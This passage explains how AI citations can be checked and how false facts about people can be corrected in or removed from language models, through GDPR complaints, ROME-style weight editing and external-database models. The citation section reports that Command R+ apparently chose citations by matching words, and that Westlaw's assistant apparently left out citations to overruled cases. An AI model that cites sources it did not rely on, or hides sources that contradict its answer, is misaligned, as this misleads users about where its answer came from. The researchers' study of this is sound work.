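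Another model can do some of the checking. Demir gave models excerpts from court opinions that cite an earlier case, with the description of that case's ruling removed. The models had to pick the missing description from a list or answer that none of the options was right. The correct description was not on the list for 1,670 of the 5,314 excerpts. Six inexpensive models, with little or no reasoning, still picked a wrong description for 38% to 86% of those excerpts.

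Demir also tested *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them picked a wrong description in only 30% of the same cases, but it also picked "none" in 26% of the cases where the correct description was available. Accepting a language model's answer only when a decision model picked the same option halved the wrong citations but sent more cases to a person for review. A law firm would probably accept the extra reviews, since an unnecessary review takes one extra lookup and a wrong citation can end up in front of a judge.

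### Did the model use it?

The trace test is meant to answer this question, which is the hardest of the three because a correct citation looks the same whether or not the model relied on the document.

Wallat and colleagues looked for signs that a model was answering from its weights and then citing a document that matched. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. For each ordinary factual question, they gave the model five Wikipedia passages to answer from. They picked short phrases that had a citation in the model's answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each phrase to the end of another document, with no context that would make it evidence for anything. Then they asked the question again.

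When the altered document was random, the model cited it for the planted phrase in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited before, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

This is good evidence that Command R+ often chose citations by matching words. But the 57% is a share of the planted documents in one version of the test, so it does not show that 57% of the model's citations were unfaithful, although the paper's abstract gives that impression. Citing a relevant document that contains the right phrase is also not absurd. The test covered only one model, now more than two years old, so the 57% is not an estimate for current products, although Khan and Bhuyan were still studying the same behaviour in 2026.

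Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then search for sources to attach to it, so the citations cannot show how the model reached the answer. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's assistant sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. In one example, the wording of an uncited sentence also appeared in a Missouri case listed below the answer, and the state's supreme court had overruled that case on that point. They guessed that the assistant added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as no longer good law. If so, it was removing the citations that would have shown readers the rule had been overruled.

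In practice, only the publisher can run the trace test on a legal research tool, because a law firm cannot edit the publisher's copy of a Supreme Court opinion the way a hospital can change a figure in its own drug handbook. The products in the Stanford study also listed the documents they had retrieved but did not show which passages the model received.

A lawyer can rely on a cited case that exists, supports the claim and is still good law, so for a single answer it may not matter much whether the model drew on the database or its own weights. The source matters more when the law changes. A publisher can add *Dobbs* to its database on the day of the ruling, but a model that answers from its weights and then looks for a matching document may keep giving the old standard. This could be why Ask Practical Law AI cited three articles that contradicted its answer on abortion, although a model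 that misread the articles could have given the same answer.

Unlike MYCIN's explanations, a language model's citations do not come from a record of how the program reached its answer. They also cannot show which relevant cases the search missed, and poor retrieval was the most common cause of error in Lexis+ AI's answers.

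## Correcting a false statement in the weights: the ChatGPT complaints and model editing

A legal publisher that finds an error in its database can correct the entry. ChatGPT had no such database when OpenAI released it in November 2022, and it answered from its weights. People who found false statements about themselves in its answers have since tried to get them corrected under European data protection law.

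Their rights are strong on paper. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Article 15 lets a person ask for a copy of the data and for its source, Article 16 lets them demand that it be corrected, and Article 17 lets them demand that it be erased. This is straightforward for a customer file, where a clerk can find the record and copy, change or delete it.

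### A date of birth and a murder story

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for this person instead of answering that it didn't know, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’* (Meyer, 2024) identified the public figure as Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb.

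According to noyb, OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the date because it had no way to correct data in the model. It could filter prompts containing the complainant's name, but this would have blocked everything about that person. OpenAI also did not say which data it held or where the data came from. noyb asked the authority to investigate, make OpenAI answer the access request, and impose a fine.

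The second complaint was about a much more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) states that nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. The answer did get his home town and number of sons right. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that it gave accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary limit on the processing of Holmen's data and suggested a fine.

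The two requests pose different technical problems. An engineer could in principle replace a wrong date of birth with the right one. The murder story, however, probably didn't exist before ChatGPT produced it. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that hallucinations are new information rather than copies of errors in the training data. If so, the weights contain no false record about Holmen that an engineer could find and delete. The engineer would have to change how the model responds to names it has almost no information about, and the correct response is usually to state that it lacks the information. Jansen also asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person counts as personal data, a question that comes before any duty of accuracy.

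### Where the complaints stand

Neither complaint has led to a decision. The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement in May 2024, and in September it concluded that the case was not Austria's alone to decide. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that the case reached a complaints unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025. It was still pending in October 2026, according to noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*. The Irish authority also took over the Holmen complaint, which noyb still listed as pending in late November 2026.

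Enforcement elsewhere has not gone much further. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR violations, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports.

A less famous complaint best shows what OpenAI can do for an individual. Someone in the Netherlands had asked for a copy of all personal data that OpenAI had used to train its models. In the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explains that it does not link its training data to identities and has no search-engine-style index for finding one person's data. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that would miss other mentions of the person. It searched for the complainant's address and found nothing. It also promised to filter the complainant's verified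 data out of future training runs, which does not change the weights of existing models.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that the weights contain no personal data, so the rights to rectification and erasure do not apply to them. The authority reasons that a model divides the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to anyone. The weights record how strongly tokens go together, for example that "ller" often follows "Mü". The authority considers this a pattern of the language and not information about a person, unlike a library card number, which points to one cardholder.

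The authority knew that researchers had got models to reproduce personal details from their training data. It answered that such attacks take expert knowledge and access to the training data, and that the EU's Court of Justice does not count identification that takes disproportionate effort. Under its position, people could still demand access, rectification or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model inside it.

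The argument from tokens is weak, because it would apply to any computer file. A hospital record is also a series of numbers, none of which refers to a patient. The important question is whether the system can reliably turn the numbers back into a statement about somebody. PPC Land's *Large language models qualify as personal data* quotes a group of researchers who reply that the format of the encoding "is irrelevant". The argument from effort is better, but it works mainly for obscure details, since nobody needs an attack to get a famous person's birthplace out of a model.

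The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, did not adopt Hamburg's view. Its Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) answered questions from the Irish authority about when a model counts as anonymous. Varytimidou, in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, quotes the board's view that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". Authorities have to decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through ordinary questions. That likelihood has to be measured for each model, so a developer could pass the test with one model and fail it with the next.

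The Hamburg authority seems to have changed its mind. In May 2025 a court in Cologne heard an attempt to stop Meta from training models on users' posts. Pesch reports in *AI hot mess* that, according to two people who attended, the head of the authority abandoned the earlier opinion during the hearing. The court let Meta go ahead. That July, Germany's federal authority, BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

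The clearest rulings so far come from copyright law. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025), a Munich regional court judgment against OpenAI, treats song lyrics that a model has memorised as copies of those lyrics. According to its headnotes, nobody has to identify a separate record in the model, because a work broken up into parameters is still physically present. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* reports that the court compared the model with an MP3 file, which isn't an exact copy of a song either. Days earlier, the High Court in London had decided that the weights of an image model neither contain nor reproduce the works it learned from, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. The Munich court ruled the same way again in July 2026. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes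 that the new judgment is not final and that OpenAI's appeal against the first is still pending.

The EU's Court of Justice is considering a related case about Google's Gemini chatbot and a publisher's news articles. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court in November that training a language model involves acts of reproduction, and treated retrieval separately, as an online use of the article. Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Gemini was trained on the publisher's articles, but presumed that the chatbot had used them to answer questions. It is easier to show that a system has retrieved a document than that the document was used to train it. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, and a ruling on copyright would not settle the meaning of personal data.

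### What web search changes

OpenAI did not edit the model for Holmen. A spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the complaint was about a version of ChatGPT since "enhanced with online search capabilities". ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, which seems to have worked, and noyb accepts in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. But noyb objects that the false information may still be inside the system, and that nobody can be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. In noyb's view, the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as much as to data it shares.

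Suppose that a violinist named Clara Hofer is from Graz, but a model's weights associate her with Salzburg. If someone asks where Hofer is from, the software finds her website and puts it into the context window, and the model answers "Graz", although its weights haven't changed. If someone instead asks for five musicians from Salzburg to invite to a festival, the model may list Hofer without looking her up. Phukan and colleagues measured this kind of failure with recent deaths.

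A removal test with search turned off would show what remains in the weights. OpenAI has replaced its models since the complaint, so the weights that produced the murder story are probably no longer in use, but replacing a model is an expensive way to correct one statement.

### How an edit to the weights works

Researchers could change single facts in a network's weights two years before noyb's first complaint. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Better methods exist now, but many still follow the same steps.

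A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The feedforward part then works on one token at a time, and its last operation multiplies a list of numbers *k* by a table of weights *W*. Meng and colleagues treat this as a kind of lookup, in which *k* is a key that identifies a subject, such as Clara Hofer, and the product *Wk* is a value that carries facts about the subject.

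The first step is to find a layer where the model recalls the fact. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on about a thousand factual statements. They ran each statement normally, then scrambled the numbers representing the subject's name, after which the model usually stopped giving the right answer. Then they ran the scrambled version again, restoring a single internal result from the normal run to see whether the answer came back. The feedforward results that did most to bring it back were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. In "Clara Hofer was born in", the model would therefore recall facts about her at "Hofer", before it processes "was born in".

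The second step is to compute what the chosen layer should produce. The software runs the model on several short texts that end in "Clara Hofer" and averages the keys to get *k*. It then searches for a value *v* that makes the model continue "Clara Hofer was born in" with "Graz". The search penalizes changes to how the model describes Clara Hofer in general, so that it still calls her a violinist.

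The third step solves for a small change to *W* that turns the old value into the new one:

*W′ = W + (v − Wk) · uᵀ / (u · k), where u = C⁻¹k*

Multiplying the new table by *k* gives *Wk + (v − Wk) = v*, so the layer now produces the value for Graz. *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and reduces the change along directions that many other subjects share, but the output for another subject with key *j* still shifts by *(u · j) / (u · k)* times as much as Hofer's. If that ratio is 0.1 for her accompanist, his or her output shifts a tenth as much. The edit slightly alters practically all of the table's roughly ten million weights in GPT-2 XL, whereas a pharmacist who corrects a MYCIN-style rule changes a single number.

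Meng and colleagues tested this by inserting false facts, because the model could not have learned those already. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was reworded. For facts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have changed, it still gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

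A successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that knowing where tracing located a fact barely helped predict which layer was best to edit. An edit may override the old association rather than remove it, which is a serious problem for erasure. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME and similar methods to delete facts from a model, then recovered them 38% of the time by rewording prompts and reading the model's intermediate layers. Deleting an entry from an external database leaves no such traces in the database, but the fact may remain in the model's weights unless its developers trained it to leave facts out.

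### Do the consequences follow?

Correcting Hofer's birthplace should change other answers. Graz is on the river Mur and Salzburg is on the Salzach, so the answer to a question about the river in her home town changes. Her home province changes too, because Graz is in Styria, but her country is still Austria.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues, who named ripple effects, turned this into a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. For example, a model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. They checked such conclusions, two-step questions, other names for the same subject, and facts that should stay the same. The editing methods of the time did not change the model's knowledge consistently. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits also work in only one direction. An edited model can correctly complete "Clara Hofer was born in" and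 still leave her out when asked for violinists born in Graz.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a harder test, MQuAKE, from questions that chain two to four facts. For example, a model edited to name a new British prime minister should also give a new answer when asked who the prime minister's spouse is. They kept only chains whose individual facts the model could already state. Before any edit, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, answered 43.4% of the chained questions correctly. After ROME edits, it could state 90.8% of the new facts when asked directly, but it answered only 7.6% of the chained questions correctly. Having the model write out its reasoning first raised this to 18.1%, probably because the new fact then appeared in the text and the model could use it in the next step.

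*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) suggests why chained questions are so hard. To answer the river question, a model first has to identify Hofer's home town, which it does in the early layers, and then the town's river, which it does in later ones. Each layer runs only once per token, so if the model identifies the town too late, it has already passed the layers that hold facts about the town. In up to 66% of the cases the model had got wrong, the researchers could get the right answer by copying a hidden state from a late layer back into an earlier one. An edited fact has the same difficulty, because in a later step the model may try to retrieve it from layers that the edit did not change.

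### Editing under realistic conditions

Even the direct edits succeed less often when the test resembles ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied current methods to facts from standard question sets and had the edited models write their answers freely. The success rate was 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in earlier work.

Most of the difference came from how earlier researchers had marked the answers, which gave models help that ChatGPT doesn't get from its users. To test an answer of several tokens, they gave the model the correct earlier tokens at each step and asked only for the next one. If the right answer was "Graz, in Styria" and the model began with "Salzburg", the test replaced it with "Graz" before the model continued. The test also stopped where the right answer stopped, so a model that would write "Graz, in Styria" and then "but grew up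 in Salzburg, where she was born" would get full marks.

A company that corrected its model on request would also have to make many edits, one after another. Each edit is calculated for the current weights, which the next edit then changes. Yang and colleagues found that the methods failed drastically after only 1,000 sequential edits. ChatGPT has more than enough users to produce 1,000 valid requests for rectification.

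Newer methods are better at this. AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds one step to ROME. It removes any component of each change that would alter the layer's output for a large sample of existing knowledge. *UltraEdit* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy stays high after up to a million edits. If that also holds when the model writes freely, it would answer the objection about the number of edits. It would not by itself answer the objection about consequences, because a model with a million corrected birthplaces could still give outdated answers to questions that depend on them.

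OpenAI said in 2024 that it could not correct a date of birth. This was therefore too strong if it meant that no method existed, but reasonable if it meant that no correction would hold in every wording and carry through to the person's age in any year. The GDPR requires every reasonable step, and the authorities have not yet decided whether an unreliable edit counts as one.

### Putting the correction in the prompt

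The method that did best in the ripple-effects study left the weights unchanged. The researchers put the new fact at the start of the prompt and then asked the question, which is called *in-context editing*. Zhong and colleagues similarly found with MQuAKE that it worked best to keep corrected facts outside the weights. Their method, MeLLo, stores all edits in a separate list. The model breaks a question into smaller ones, answers each provisionally, and checks the answer against the list before going on. MeLLo is therefore a small knowledge store with retrieval.

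The old fact can still interfere, because it affects how the model plans its answer as well as the answer itself. A model that associates Hofer with Salzburg may begin to reason about the Salzach as soon as it reads the river question, then try to reconcile that with the note about Graz. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) examined this interference in *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* and found that simply inserting new facts often made performance worse, especially on questions with several steps.

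Their method, DecKER, has the model write the plan first, with blanks in place of the facts:

1. Clara Hofer was born in [town].
2. The river that runs through [town] is [river].

The system then fills in the blanks in order. It searches the list of edits for an entry that fits the first blank, has the model check the match, and writes "Graz". There is no edit about rivers, so the model supplies "Mur" from its weights. Wang and colleagues found that this method did significantly better than earlier in-context methods on multi-step questions. The plan would be the same whichever town Hofer came from, much as NEOMYCIN's strategy contained no medical terms. Questions whose plan depends on the facts would be harder; for example, if Hofer came from a village with no river, the second step would make no sense.

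### A memory that later steps can read again

Web search and in-context editing both leave the weights unchanged. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, tested whether a different internal design would let an edit to the network itself carry through to answers that depend on the edited fact. Niu trained small models on an artificial world of facts, so that it was possible to find exactly where a model stored each fact. The questions had two steps, like the one about Hofer's river.

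The models came in four designs, all with the equivalent of 12 layers. One was an ordinary network, and another ran the same three layers four times in a loop. The other two added a shared memory to each of these designs, and the model read this memory three times while working on a question. The memory was a trained part of the network, made up of many small units, and the model learned which unit to use for which fact.

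Niu used a ROME-style edit to change the first fact in a chain, the equivalent of moving Hofer from Salzburg to Graz. A two-step question was included only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit and the direct edit had worked. To succeed, the model then had to change its answer to the one the new fact implied, which in the Hofer example means from "Salzach" to "Mur". The table gives the range over five training runs of each design.

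| Design | Two-step answers that changed correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0–3% |
| Looped network | 4–30% |
| Ordinary network with shared memory | 71–96% |
| Looped network with shared memory | 78–92% |

In the two designs without a memory, the direct edit worked every time, but the networks didn't use the new fact in two-step questions. One likely reason is that the ordinary network had learned many two-step answers as separate facts, like the old dosing chart that still lists 300 mg after the pharmacy has changed the dose. In the looped network with memory, the unit that supplied a fact for a direct question also supplied it when the fact was the second step of a longer one, so an edit there affects both kinds of question. Looping alone was not enough because, although the network reused the same weights at each pass, Niu found no separate place in them to write the new fact.

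This is strong evidence about these small models, since the worst run with a memory did far better than the best run without one. Niu does not claim that the result carries over to models trained on ordinary text, which have learned each fact from thousands of different sentences and may not keep it in one place even if they have a memory. EngramEdit tries to extend the approach to such models by making its corrections in a lookup table of learned memories inside a language model.

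The edits also had side effects, especially on facts stored in the same unit as the edited one. In the looped network with memory, an edit changed between 5% and 50% of those facts, compared with about 0.1% of randomly chosen unrelated answers and about 1.5% of those in a separate test set. When Niu cut the number of units from 128 to 13, so that more facts shared each one, edits carried through less well than before, but still better than in the designs without a memory.

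## Limited memory language models: training a model not to memorise facts

ROME and similar methods change facts that a network has already memorised, and traces of the old facts can remain. It might be easier to keep facts out of the weights from the start. The SILO researchers did this by withholding whole documents from training, but this left their model poor at predicting that kind of text. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, proposed training on the whole document except the facts.

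They called the result a large memory language model (LMLM), after the database attached to it. The 2026 version, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, keeps the abbreviation but changes the name to limited memory language model, after the small amount of knowledge that stays in the weights.

### One sentence about Napoleon

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a sentence that states Napoleon's date of birth, birthplace and mother's name. To write it, a model needs to know that people are born on some date, in some place, to some mother. Zhao and colleagues want this general knowledge in the weights, because the model can use it in many other sentences. The specific date, town and name are true only of Napoleon, so they belong in the database.

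The first step is annotation. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small sample of passages, and a filter discarded the worst tenth of its work. Some of the discarded queries depended on words that came later in the passage, which a model writing from left to right could not have known. A Llama model with 8 billion weights learned from the remaining examples and then annotated about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. It wrote each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, and inserted it just before the place where the text states the fact:

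*Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.*

The same fact went into the database, which ended up with 54.6 million entries.

The second step is training. A model normally learns by reducing its *loss*, which is large when it gave the correct next token a low probability. Zhao and colleagues changed the formula in one respect:

*loss = −Σ mₜ · ln p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)*

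Here *xₜ* is the token at position *t*. The *mask*, *mₜ*, is 0 for the value inside the brackets and for the marker that closes them, and 1 for everything else. The model is therefore trained to open a query at the right place and to write "Napoleon" and "Birth Date" in it, but not to predict the bracketed date.

The date outside the brackets still counts towards the loss, but the model can copy it from inside them. Suppose an ordinary model gives the correct date a probability of 0.001. Its loss on the date is 6.9, and training will push it to memorise the answer. An LMLM can copy the date, so it may give it a probability of 0.95. Its loss is then only 0.05, and training does little to make it memorise the date.

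After writing "Napoleon was born on", the finished model opens a query and fills in the entity and the relation. The software then pauses the model and searches the database for the entry whose embedding is closest to the query's, so a query for "Birthday" can match an entry filed under "Birth Date". The software inserts the value, and the model continues writing. If no entry is similar enough, the software inserts "unknown".

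### A small model with a large database

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 to 382 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. For comparison, they trained standard models of the same sizes on the same articles without the queries. They used three tests:

- **FactScore** asks for short biographies, splits them into single claims, and reports the share that a trusted source supports.
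- **T-REx** asks the model to complete a statement, and accepts the right answer anywhere in the first five words.
- **PopQA** here means 1,399 questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 382 million weights | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| LMLM, 382 million weights | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |

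With the database, the small model came close to Llama 2, which has eighteen times as many weights, and did far better on obscure subjects. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because its training text, its database and much of the test material came from Wikipedia. To make sure that the model used the database, the researchers also forced a lookup at the blank in each T-REx statement and made the query markers more likely while it wrote biographies. The scores therefore measure how well the model queries the database and uses the result, more than how well it judges when to query.

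Keeping facts out of the model did not noticeably harm its general language ability. On five multiple-choice tests of language understanding, the LMLM averaged 37.8% and the standard model 37.7%. But random guessing would score 30.7%, so models this small had little ability that could be harmed.

In another experiment, the researchers varied how many facts they moved to the database, starting with those that were hardest for an ordinary model to learn. The hardest facts included the name of a biomedical company that a politician had once run, while the easiest included Kagoshima District's location in Kagoshima Prefecture, which anyone could guess from the name. In a model with 176 million weights, moving the harder half of the facts raised FactScore from 10.1% to 26.1%, and moving the rest raised it only to 30.6%. A developer could leave the easy facts in the weights and lose little accuracy,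 but would then have no simple way to correct or delete them.

### Correcting an entry

Correcting a fact in an LMLM means changing a value in the database. Zhao and colleagues tested whether answers that depend on the fact also change, using a revised version of MQuAKE, the benchmark of chained questions on which edits to the weights had done badly. The LMLM answered 69.6% of 1,000 of its questions correctly after the edits. The best of the earlier methods in their comparison scored 61.8%, and MeLLo, which also stores corrections outside the weights, scored 19.3%.

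The model does well here because it answers a chained question by looking up each fact in turn. Asked about the river in Clara Hofer's home town, it would query her birthplace, get the corrected value "Graz", and then query the river in Graz. It should not give the old answer, "Salzach", unless it has memorised it.

But the experiment favoured the LMLM in two ways. The researchers first trained it on 5,334 similar questions, and they replaced its own database with the benchmark's set of facts, which they describe as an upper-bound setting. A database that a program has extracted from an encyclopedia is messier. It might contain one entry for Hofer's birthplace and another for her home province, so someone who corrected only the birthplace would leave the province wrong.

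### Deleting an entry

*Unlearning* means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers attempt this with ordinary models by training them further, which often damages other knowledge. They can instead delete the entries for that data from an LMLM's database.

The usual test of forgetting is a benchmark called TOFU, which consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model cannot have learned about them from anywhere else. Researchers first train a model on all 200, then try to make it forget some of them, in this case ten. They compare the result with a model trained only on the other 190. A statistical test checks whether the two models' answers about the ten authors differ, and a *p*-value above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting. TOFU also measures how well the model still answers questions about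 the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

A Llama model with 1 billion weights, trained in the ordinary way on all the authors, scored 0.60 for usefulness. NPO, a leading method that trains a model away from the unwanted answers, passed the forgetting test with a *p*-value of 0.14 but reduced usefulness to 0.45. Most of the other methods failed this test, and the simplest one reduced usefulness to zero. Zhao and colleagues adapted the same Llama model to use a database and deleted the ten authors' entries. The adapted model passed with a *p*-value of 0.31, and the deletion did not lower its usefulness score of 0.55. The two models' usefulness scores are not strictly comparable, because parts of the score work differently when the text contains queries.

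A high *p*-value means only that the test detected no difference, so 0.31 is not evidence of better forgetting than 0.14. Deletion's advantage is that it passed the test without side effects and required no training.

The invented authors are also easier to delete than a real person. The researchers assumed that the database contained everything about them and knew exactly which entries to remove. Information about a real person is likely to be scattered across entries. Zhao and colleagues' database has 9.5 million entities and 8.5 million different names for relations, so "Birth Date" and "Date of Birth" may well be separate entries. Since the search accepts near matches, the model could still find one after the other is deleted.

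In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026), Raeesi and Roed found that a little of the deleted information survived. The residual was 0.7% with the database that Zhao and colleagues released, and 13.6% with the most adversarial variant they tested. Rewording the prompt did not independently change how much survived. They conclude that the limits of unlearning depend mainly on the database administrator, not the model. This is fairly good news for anyone who has to comply with a deletion request, because an administrator can search a database for leftover entries, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

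Deletion would not have helped Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because a database probably wouldn't have had an entry about him. Without an entry, a lookup would return "unknown", and Zhao and colleagues did not train their model on what to write after that. The model might say it has no information, or it might invent something.

### Co-LMLM: a query without words

An entity, a relation and a value are enough to record a date of birth, but a lot of factual text does not fit that form. For example, one sentence that Feldman and colleagues give their annotator as an example is about a writer who "spent nine months" with a high-school basketball team. Their model, Co-LMLM, stores phrases like this as ordinary text. It also does not write out its queries. When it needs a fact, it produces a special marker and uses its hidden state at that marker as the query. The hidden state reflects all the text so far,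 whereas a written query contains only a few words of it.

Co-LMLM, like a kNN-LM, searches with hidden states. But a kNN-LM searches at every token and retrieves single tokens, while Co-LMLM searches only where a fact should appear and retrieves a readable phrase linked to its source document.

To prepare the training text, Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated 60,000 documents, and two small models learned from these to annotate the rest. One marks the facts, and the other writes a question and a short paraphrase for each. For the Napoleon sentence, the question could be "When was Napoleon born?" and the paraphrase "15 August 1769". The paraphrase goes into the text ahead of the original words, where a retrieved value would appear, and the mask excludes it from the loss as in LMLM:

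*masked loss = −Σ ln p(xₜ | all earlier tokens), summed only over tokens outside the marked facts*

So the model learns to restate a retrieved fact in words that suit the sentence, not just to repeat it.

It also has to learn to produce useful queries. This is the purpose of a second, *contrastive* loss, which pulls the hidden state at the marker towards the embedding of the question that the fact answers, and pushes it away from those of other questions. In its usual form, this loss is

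*contrastive loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]*

where *s⁺* is the similarity between the hidden state and the right question, and the sum covers the right question and the wrong ones. Feldman and colleagues set τ to 0.07, which makes the loss sensitive to small differences. If the right question has a similarity of 0.9 and a single wrong one has 0.6, the fraction in brackets is already 0.986. The training program adds a quarter of this loss to the masked loss and reduces both together.

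Reading the query from the hidden state is also faster. It took about 2 milliseconds per lookup, compared with 29 for a version of the model that wrote out a question of about 13 tokens. That version was also less accurate, scoring 7.5% on a set of difficult factual questions where Co-LMLM scored 21.7%.

### Answers with and without the database

Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights on Wikipedia, and another with 360 million weights mainly on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The Wikipedia database had 240 million entries, and one that also covered the web pages had 2.2 billion.

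The table gives scores for the 360-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. TriviaQA is a large set of quiz questions, and SimpleQA is a set of factual questions chosen to be difficult. The last column shows a removal test, in which the researchers prevented the model from producing the marker that starts a lookup.

| Test | Standard model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, no lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 16.2% | 46.5% | 13.5% |
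| SimpleQA | 0.3% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| TriviaQA | 7.5% | 31.4% | 6.0% |
| T-REx | 46.3% | 47.4% | 27.4% |
| FactScore | 10.0% | 34.2% | 18.7% |

The 46.5% on PopQA is not directly comparable with the 50.8% that Zhao and colleagues reported, because they rewrote the questions as unfinished sentences, which suit a small model better. When Feldman and colleagues retrained an LMLM of the same size with an improved version of the original method, it scored 26.6% on PopQA and 5.6% on SimpleQA.

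The paper also reports that the model trained on web pages scored 21.7% on SimpleQA, about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is striking for such a small model, but the scores are not directly comparable, because SimpleQA is meant to measure what a model can answer from its weights and Co-LMLM was consulting a database.

In the removal test, the T-REx results give the clearest evidence about memorisation. After training on Wikipedia, the standard model completed 46.3% of the statements. Co-LMLM, trained on the same articles, completed only 27.4% without lookups, so the mask evidently kept out many facts that an ordinary model picks up. The gap was similar for LMLM, which completed 38.5% without its database, compared with 52.0% for its standard counterpart. PopQA is weaker evidence because the standard model scored only 16.2% there, so a score of 13.5% may just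 mean that neither model had learned many facts about obscure subjects.

The remaining 27.4% may reflect guessing rather than memorised knowledge. For example, one T-REx statement says that Jaideep Sahni, born in 1968, is an Indian ____, and the expected word is "actor". A model with no knowledge of Sahni could easily guess that within five words.

Some knowledge also stays in the weights by design. The annotation instructions for Co-LMLM say to skip anything an educated adult would know without looking it up, such as the capital of France, but to mark the date of the Battle of Gettysburg. The rule of thumb is to mark a fact if someone would plausibly search for it. This is a practical way to decide what counts as a fact, but it means that nobody can correct the skipped common knowledge by editing the database.

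Other facts get into the weights by mistake. In a check of 25 Wikipedia articles, the annotators overlooked 19 of 723 facts, but only 76% of their annotations were fully correct. Some of the questions they wrote revealed a fact from later in the article, and Feldman and colleagues note that this puts the fact into the weights.

The test could also underestimate what the weights contain. Co-LMLM has always had a lookup available at this kind of point in a sentence, so without lookups it may be bad at stating things it has learned. On FactScore, unlike on T-REx, Co-LMLM without lookups did better than the standard model, with biographies that were 18.7% accurate against 10.0%. Perhaps it made vaguer claims, which are more likely to be true.

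TOFU's authors are invented, so a model can't guess the details of their lives. Feldman and colleagues repeated the unlearning test with Co-LMLM by adding these authors to its Wikipedia database, training it on the questions, then deleting ten authors' entries. Co-LMLM also passed, with no loss of usefulness. This result is better evidence than the T-REx score that the mask works, at least for facts that the annotators have marked properly.

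### Missed and wrong lookups

A failed lookup matters more when the weights contain few facts. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA answers from the model trained on web pages, of which 45 were wrong. In 32, the model had searched at the right point but retrieved the wrong information. In 12, it had not searched for the fact it needed, and in one it had retrieved the right answer but not used it. This suggests that the model nearly always follows its database when the search works, though the researchers did not run a conflict test with deliberately false entries.

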